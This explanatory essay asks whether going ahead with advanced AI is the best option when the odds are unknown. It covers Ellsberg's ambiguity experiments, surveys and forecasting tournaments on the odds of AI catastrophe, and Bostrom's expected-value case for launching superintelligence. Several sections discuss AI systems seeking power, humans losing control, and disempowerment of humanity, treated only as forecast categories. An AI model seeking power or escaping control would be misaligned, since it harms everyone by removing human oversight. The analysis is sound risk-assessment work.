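# Deciding about advanced AI when the odds are unknown: whether an uncertain chance of a good outcome is the best option available

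## What is the choice, and why are its odds unknown?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is advanced AI that far exceeds them. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and people disagree sharply about whether they should. Some hope for cures for most diseases and much longer lives, while others fear harms as severe as the death of everyone. One position is that no available option is safe, because human institutions (governments, courts, companies, scientific bodies and international agreements) have a poor enough record that carrying on without advanced AI is also a gamble. On this view, humanity should take whichever uncertain chance looks best, and that chance is advanced AI.

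As of December 2026, the people building advanced AI think the choice will come soon. In January, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". On a Saturday in September, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders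 are telling us plainly*), though their companies have kept building.

### The argument and its premises

Set out as an argument, the position needs five premises:

1. Every course open to humanity carries a serious chance of disaster.
2. It is possible to compare the courses although their odds are unknown.
3. Going ahead compares better than leaving matters to human institutions without advanced AI.
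4. No third course, such as waiting, does better than going ahead.
5. Those who choose may take the risk for everyone.

If all five hold, going ahead is the best course available, and the people in a position to take it may do so.

If every course is dangerous, there is no safe alternative to advanced AI. That doesn't settle which course is best, since one could still be ten times worse than another. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) explicitly describes the choice as "between different risky trajectories". Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and other powerful technologies pose a threat to civilisation that looks set to grow. Bostrom compares the decision to one about risky surgery for a fatal condition.

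Whether that is enough depends on what counts as a disaster. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers whether to sign a treaty that would stop frontier AI development, and lists the consequences of a mistake on each side. Wrongly declining to sign ends in human extinction. A nation that wrongly signs would lose the economic, military, scientific and medical benefits of AI, and perhaps its position against countries that stay outside the treaty or break it. Those losses are heavy but fall short of extinction, so someone who reserves "disaster" for the end of civilisation needs a separate argument that human institutions, left without advanced AI, have a serious chance of bringing that end about. No such argument is needed if ordinary deaths also count, since some 62 million people die each year on Bostrom's daily figure.

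Going ahead means building and deploying advanced AI as fast as possible. Waiting means delaying until specified evidence of safety is available. Halting means stopping indefinitely, as under the treaty of unlimited duration that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2025. Leaving matters to human institutions without advanced AI means halting, so an argument for going ahead must show separately that it is better than halting and better than waiting.

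Waiting and halting look the same at first. They differ in whether anyone has said in advance which findings would end the delay, and a pause with no such list is in effect a halt. Actual proposals also mix the courses of action. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. That somewhat weakens the premise that nothing does better than going ahead, and it comes from a writer with considerable sympathy for the general position.

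### Best available and acceptable

An option can be the best available without being acceptable. Suppose a storm traps a mountain guide and six clients near a summit, and the two routes down carry a 20 percent and a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. The 20 percent route is the best available, but it is hardly acceptable if the clients signed up for a risk of at most 1 percent. Which option is best also depends on the alternatives. If the party could sit out the storm in a hut at a risk of half a percent, the 20 percent route would no longer be the best available, though it would be exactly as dangerous as before. More than one option can be acceptable, too. On a calm day with two routes at 0.1 and 0.5 percent, the clients could accept either, though only the safer one is best.

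An option is the "best available" only in comparison with the others on the list, whereas it is "acceptable" if it meets a standard that stays the same when the list changes. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses a related contrast between optimising, which means seeking the top option, and satisficing, which means seeking one that is good enough by some criterion.

Calling an option unacceptable changes what the guide ought to do next, even when every alternative is worse and the guide has to get down somehow. It gives the guide reason to search harder for a hut and to ask the clients before committing them to the descent. Showing that an option is the best available does not show that anyone may impose it on others. The argument relies entirely on the premise about taking the risk for everyone to show that.

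### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

Unlike the mountain example, the decision about AI has no numerical odds that the parties agree on, which is a good part of why it is difficult.

When the odds can be expressed as numbers, the usual method uses two concepts, credence and expected value. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring credences by people's willingness to bet, so that someone willing to bet at odds of 2 to 1 against a claim would have a credence of 1/3 in it. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 1/3, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of about $33, so by this measure it is worth more than $30 in hand.

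In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight asked when people are entitled to such probabilities. He reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people know, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer, for example, cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which no such group exists, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The arrival of advanced AI seems a clear case of uncertainty, because it would happen only once.

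Knight also made a concession that supports the argument for going ahead. Knight thought that when a person faces a single case in isolation, the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty doesn't affect what they do. They form an opinion, express it as a probability and treat it like any other probability. If so, the missing odds are not a great obstacle, because each of us can choose using our best guess.

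*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a simple case in which people do not behave like that. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV, on one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Pays $100 on | Winning balls | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 | 1/3 |
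| II | black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II, and also IV to III. No set of probabilities fits both preferences. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the player's credences in red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II implies *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III implies *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first result. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction. The pair of choices violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which an event that pays the same in two bets should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing under both I and II, and $100 under both III and IV, so it should not affect either choice.

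A second experiment uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Players typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix, whether they are betting on red or black. Their credences cannot explain this preference, because they would need a credence below one half in both red and black from the unknown urn, and the two credences must add up to one.

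According to Ellsberg, these players are avoiding ambiguity. Ambiguity is a feature of a person's information about the odds, and it depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of that information. It can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the evidence or the experts conflict. Ellsberg's examples include the results of research and development.

The experiments are better evidence of how people choose than of how they should. Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Some respondents, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed Savage's axioms, and when in doubt they tended to treat the unknown colours as equally likely. Another economist, Howard Raiffa, suspected that the rest needed more training. But a number of thoughtful people, including Savage himself, reconsidered their choices in light of the axioms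 and stood by those choices. So declining to act on a best guess about AI as though it were a known probability is at least consistent with how some thoughtful people choose after reflection.

The urn also shows that some bets can be compared even when their odds are unknown. Bet IV wins whenever bet II wins, and also wins on yellow, so it is at least as good whatever the mix. Comparison is harder when the ranges overlap, as they do for bet I, whose chance of winning is exactly 1/3, and bet II, whose chance is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 5 to 50 percent if humanity goes ahead with advanced AI and at 10 to 20 percent if it halts. Philosophers call a range like this an imprecise credence. Neither course is safer across the whole range, so comparing them requires a further rule, and decision theorists disagree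 about which rule to use.

### Deep uncertainty, and why advanced AI is a case of it

Ellsberg's player is well informed compared with anyone deciding about AI. The player knows which colours are in the urn, understands how the draw works and would like the $100. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, were concerned with decisions in which much of this is missing as well. Deep uncertainty, in their definition, exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

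- the models that describe how the main driving forces are related
- the probability distributions for the key variables
- the value of the alternative outcomes

A person with firm credences may feel no deep uncertainty when deciding alone but still face it as a voter or minister, because others with equally firm credences disagree. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* criticises "predict-then-act" methods, which require a forecast before anyone can choose, as a source of overconfidence. Mogensen and Thorstad describe deeper levels of uncertainty, including cases in which people have not thought of some outcomes that matter.

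Advanced AI meets all the conditions on the list, including the one about probabilities. It has not arrived yet, so nobody can check a forecaster's record of predicting when it will. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Older predictions have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

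Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates look remote now, but the two questions are closely related and their answers were still 69 years apart. Developers also can't make up for the missing record by inspecting their systems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that they have only a minimal ability to explain why a model made one decision and not another.

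More data might not make the experts agree, because they also hold different models of how AI progress works. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They trace much of this disagreement to different views on whether larger versions of present methods will be enough, how fast the economy would absorb the results, and how quickly capabilities would grow once AI did most AI research.

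Progress during 2026 has made an early plateau less plausible. How fast growth would be after that point is still unknown, and probably matters most for this argument. Growth over several years would leave time to notice a failure and correct it, but growth over a few weeks inside a laboratory might not. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), experts disagree even about whether the world is heading for AI that transforms society.

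Two people who accept all the same forecasts could still choose differently because their values differ, and measuring AI systems won't settle that disagreement. Bostrom's analysis uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, each year of delay matters a great deal because many of those people will die during it. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later, which makes extinction a far greater loss than a delay of some decades.

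Another difficulty would remain even if everyone trusted the forecasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that a forecast giving some event a 20 percent chance is little help in judging whether a particular policy would change that chance. Comparing going ahead, waiting and halting requires a separate estimate for each, covering the same kinds of disaster over the same years. The estimates can also affect what they describe, unlike bets on Ellsberg's urn, which don't change the balls. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and so may speed up development.

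This is not total ignorance, because computing power and investment can be measured. Sarma and colleagues rate both as robust signals, though they help estimate when advanced AI might come and hardly help estimate whether it would be safe. The lack of odds does not favour either side. Someone who answers a forecast of doom with "nobody knows" needs a further argument to claim that halting would be worse. It is equally inconsistent to dismiss every promised benefit as speculation and then treat the probability of catastrophe as known.

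## How much do the published odds of an AI catastrophe tell us?

Most published odds of an AI catastrophe come from surveys of AI researchers, projects that compare experts with practised forecasters, or individuals who give their own estimates. Group medians range from about 0.1 percent to 25 percent. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some is due to people answering different questions.

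### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe an October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) answered. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* defending the methods that another round took place in 2024, but that the results were still to come.

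Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent, the same as in 2016 and 2022, and the mean was 9 percent. Overall, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

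Each respondent also received, at random, one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

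Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them together. Yet its median estimate is 10 percent, while the median for all of them is 5 percent. Different people answered each question, and the share who put the chance at 10 percent or more differed only slightly, at 51 percent for loss of control and 47 percent for all causes. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a difference that small can move the median from 5 to 10.

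It is also unclear which outcome the respondents feared. AI Impacts concedes that the survey's wording does not separate literal extinction from disempowerment, and that some evidence suggests literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total.

### Experts against forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. From June to October they made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the period to 2100:

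| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to close the gap between the two sides, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

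In 2022 the organisers could not yet reward people for being right about 2100, so they scored participants on how well they predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. In both groups, the people who did well at this gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction. Hadshar warns against reading much into the pattern, because the superforecasters who scored well did so by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

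The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with 22 people chosen because they strongly disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that over eight weeks the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' forecasts closer. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close about 5 percent of the gap.

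Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. These outcomes included extinction, major population decline and very low well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. That is little comfort to someone choosing between going ahead and waiting. If the sceptics are right, there are centuries to learn how to avoid the danger.

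The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June, panellists estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI by 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. In the second case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent.

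Deciding requires a separate estimate for each course of action, and these figures come closer to that than the earlier ones. They still aren't estimates of the risk from going ahead and the risk from halting. AI could progress slowly because the methods stop working, even with every company trying as hard as ever, and that world might be more or less dangerous than one in which governments had stopped development by treaty.

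The forecasts also give some support to the first premise of the argument for going ahead, since the superforecasters did not think a world without advanced AI would be safe. Hadshar reports that they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at about 9 percent. They put the chance of one from nuclear weapons at 4 percent, almost twice their figure for AI. However, they rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

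### Individual estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He gave this estimate after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the panel's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert gave a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050, and most of humanity could survive that catastrophe.

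Hubinger works closely with these systems, which is a reason to listen, but other well-informed people reach very different figures. Hadshar lists several, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 and a writer named Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005 percent chance of extinction from AI by the same year. Others decline to give a number. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people misusing AI are the greater danger. The first claim assumes that intelligence brings goodwill, so it will reassure only people who already believe that.

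### What would make such a number informative

A weather forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain can justify the figure by pointing to thousands of comparable past days, a model of the atmosphere that meteorologists check against each new day, and a record showing that it rained on about 30 percent of the days with that forecast. Forecasters with such a record are called calibrated.

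The comparable past days are a reference class, like the group of similar instances that Knight required for risk. AI catastrophe has no obvious reference class. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with drug safety. Nobody knows in advance how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, can test for it and can count the cases. With frontier AI, analysts cannot list the harms they would have to count.

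People can still choose a reference class, but their estimate will then depend mostly on which one they choose. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. Both observations are sound, and it's hard to see what evidence would show which one applies to advanced AI.

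A model could do without a reference class if it had passed tests of its own. The best-known attempt at one is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who split the question into steps. In Hadshar's summary, Carlsmith gave 65 percent to AI systems of the relevant kind becoming feasible by 2070. Given that, there was an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to deploy them, a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and a 65 percent chance that some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. The product is

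0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14.

The steps make it easier to see where two people disagree. But each input is a subjective probability that isn't based on counted cases, and modest changes to the inputs can greatly change the result. Raising all four inputs by 15 percentage points gives 33 percent, and lowering them by the same amount gives 4 percent. Someone could accept Carlsmith's structure and reach either figure without holding any unusual opinion.

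### How the forecasts have fared

The remaining evidence is the forecasters' records. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. AI had progressed much faster than the forecasters expected. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not underestimating technology in general.

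More recent forecasts have had the same trouble. In April and May 2026, the institute's panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

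A single result is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI will solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Such a solution well before 2040 would not refute even the quarter of experts who gave 30 percent or less, according to the summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), because things with a 30 percent chance do happen. Only a run of similar forecasts can test a probability, and most of the misses in forecasts of AI progress are in the same direction.

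The tournament data do not support the idea that people who predicted AI's progress better should also be trusted more about its dangers. Overall, experts and superforecasters had nearly the same accuracy on the short-range questions. Individuals' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the best short-range forecasters were not systematically more or less worried than the others.

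Skill at short-range forecasting might also mislead. On the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little to happen works well on such questions, but it would fail if an AI catastrophe occurred.

The misses give sceptics some reason to raise their estimates. After the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. By the forecasters' own reasoning, people who now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2022 should multiply the old figures by roughly three or four, which would still leave the two groups far apart.

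Waiting for the outcome will not settle which estimate is right either. Suppose one person gives catastrophe by 2100 a 5 percent chance and another 30 percent, and the century ends without one. The first person thought this outcome 95 percent likely and the second 70 percent, so it supports the first estimate over the second by only 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. The ratio would reach about 21 to 1 if ten technologies of equal and independent risk all turned out harmless.

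### Wording and selection

Some of the variation in published odds comes from how the question is phrased. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. They gave other respondents fixed years and asked for the probability by each one, and those answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away.

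An earlier study by Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect for catastrophe itself. College graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Researchers who answer "5 percent" may therefore only mean "small". AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, because someone who means 0.0001 percent would type 0 or 1 rather than 5, and because researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that researchers who answer 5 percent don't mean 0.0001 percent, but weaker grounds for thinking they don't mean 1 percent.

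Published odds also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, respondents saw a more than 10 percent chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as catastrophic, so these odds are less alarming than they first appear beside the forecasts above. Even specialists can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after a reader noticed that it had presented predictions about other people's later verdicts as ordinary probabilities.

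The odds also depend on who answers the survey, and worried researchers might well be keener to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the AI Impacts survey's funding and to its focus on speculative scenarios. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski offer a way to see how much the choice of who takes part could matter. Their paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that the more a researcher has to assume to reach a conclusion, the less believable it is. They discuss the law with missing data in surveys and medical trials in mind, and the AI Impacts survey has missing data too.

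Of those who answered, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The share of all 20,000 researchers who would have done so depends on what we assume about the 85 percent who did not answer.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Share of all researchers contacted |
|---|---|
| None | 9% to 94% |
| Their share is within 20 points of the respondents' | 41% to 75% |
| Their share is the same as the respondents' | 58% |

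The last row gives the neatest answer but needs the strongest assumption. AI Impacts has decent evidence for something like the middle row. Its invitation did not mention risk, about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, and people who had given little thought to the social effects of such machines had the same 5 percent median on the extinction questions as everyone else. So the survey probably describes roughly what AI researchers believed in 2023. It does not show whether those beliefs were accurate, and a higher response rate would not have changed that.

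A median also conceals whether people disagree with one another or are each unsure. Half the members of one panel could be confident that some quantity will be 10 and the other half that it will be 90, while every member of another panel thinks it could be anything from 10 to 90. The two panels would have the same average, but only the first would have members who are confident and badly wrong, at least half of them, and it would be useful to find out which ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between people and about half to each person's own uncertainty. The two are harder to separate in forecasts of catastrophe, because the usual question asks for a single probability. Someone with a firm estimate of 10 percent and someone whose credence is anywhere from 1 to 40 percent may both write down "10".

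### Is a rough number better than none?

AI Impacts defends its survey partly by arguing that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it is betting on some view of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes it down. The guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. A number also lets others check the reasoning. It would be difficult to find the weak step in Carlsmith's argument if it concluded only that the risk is "serious".

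Dominitz and Manski warn of the opposite danger, that researchers reach precise conclusions by making assumptions that lack credibility, and so mislead their audiences and themselves. Manski calls this incredible certitude. They also criticize a method that may look modest, in which a researcher who doesn't know which assumption is right assigns probabilities to all the candidates, because there is commonly little credible basis for choosing those probabilities either. They prefer to make weak assumptions and report the range that follows, but this leaves open how to choose when the range is wide.

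A choice may imply only a limit on a probability, so the claim that every choice implies a number is a little too strong. Suppose someone who cares only about expected value pays $100 to insure against a loss of $10,000. They must think the loss is at least 1 percent likely, but we can't tell whether they would put it at 2 percent or 20. In the same way, a government that goes ahead with advanced AI implicitly judges the risk to be below the level that would make it stop. To judge that decision, we need to know whether the risk is above or below that level, and a range is often enough for that.

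Both positions can therefore be right about different uses of the odds. AI Impacts calls its figures rough estimates and recommends studying the problem more closely rather than acting on the exact numbers. Carpenter and colleagues propose one method for such study, in which one team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They expect this to restrain both complacency and overreaction, but not to remove the deeper uncertainty.

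### What the numbers can support

The surveys and tournaments show that some AI researchers take the danger seriously and that many sceptical forecasters don't consider it negligible. More than half of the researchers who answered gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had a median forecast of 0.12 percent, and many of them regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. A much lower figure is possible, but anyone relying on it would need strong evidence that AI is safe, not just a lack of evidence that it is dangerous.

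The published odds don't support certainty of doom either. The concerned group in that project, recruited because its members were worried, ended with a median estimate of a 20 percent chance of such a catastrophe this century, which leaves an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. Among the AI researchers who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59 percent still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

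Optimists and pessimists on the institute's 2026 panel both thought that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This is still only opinion, but people who agree on little else share it, and it counts in favour of waiting if the time gained would be put to use.

The published estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from a 30 percent chance. Reasonable changes to Carlsmith's inputs cover that whole interval, and there is no record of past forecasts that could narrow it. If going ahead is the best choice at 5 percent and a terrible one at 30, no one can justify going ahead by citing a survey median, or halting by citing Hubinger. Anyone arguing for either course has to show that it is right across the range, or give a reason to put more weight on one end.

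## Does expected value favour going ahead?

The best recent case for going ahead is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which argues that the unknown odds hardly matter. Bostrom compares how many years of life each course would give people now alive, on average, and concludes that going ahead is worthwhile at any risk up to 97 percent. If he is right, we don't need to know whether the true risk is 5 percent or 30 percent.

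Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which the player could safely decline. Bostrom prefers a comparison with heart surgery, where refusing is also dangerous. Without surgery, a patient with advanced coronary disease can expect to live several more months. A bypass operation might kill the patient on the table, and that risk is far higher than the risk of dying of the disease on any given day, but success would bring many more years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

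### The go/no-go test

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

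Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is better than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

For example, even if launching has a 96 percent chance of killing everyone immediately, it gives an average of 56 years, which is more than 40.

The general form also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly chance of death *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so a person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ without a launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with one. Launching is better if

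*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀).

In the example above, *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and the two qualities are equal. Bostrom also gives the limits for a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to treat.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking, same quality of life | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
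|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

So the limit depends heavily on the promised gain. If the gain is 20 extra years of life at ordinary quality, the limit is 33 percent. This is only just above the range of 5 to 30 percent, which we cannot narrow using published estimates, so the decision again depends on the odds.

People's interests also conflict in ways the average doesn't show. If a successful launch gave everyone 20 more years, an 80-year-old with 8 years left would gain on average at any risk below 71 percent, but a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22 percent. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

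Bostrom says in a footnote that *x* can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies as well as the chance that everyone does. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, pointed out that a launch would therefore pass the test even if it were certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would misrepresent the model, which shows only that life expectancy rises up to that point. His later models add other considerations, such as dislike of risk. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. That reply is reasonable, but it means that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

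### How dangerous is the world without advanced AI?

The surgery comparison depends on how serious the patient's condition is. For humanity, the equivalent is the baseline hazard, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe if nobody builds advanced AI. Ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, are the well-measured part of it. The model's *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, is about three times the share of the world's population that dies each year, because it spreads deaths evenly over time although most come in old age. This doesn't affect the go/no-go test, which needs only the average, but it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

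The other part is the chance of a catastrophe from war, pandemics or something else. Bostrom expects this to grow but gives no figure. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 9 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 2 percent chance that AI would cause one. The difference suggests roughly 7 percent for everything except AI, or 0.1 percent a year, although medians need not add up. The 2026 expert panel's medians for rapid AI progress imply about 5 percent. One commenter on Bostrom's paper guessed about 1 percent a year for nuclear war and disasters of similar scale, ten times the superforecasters' yearly figure.

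These estimates have the same weakness as the forecasts about AI, since nobody has a track record of predicting such events. They also describe a world in which AI development continues. AI could make engineered pandemics easier to cause or easier to stop, so a world that had halted AI development might be safer or more dangerous than the forecasts suggest. A catastrophe of this kind would also usually leave survivors. The superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 at less than 0.1 percent.

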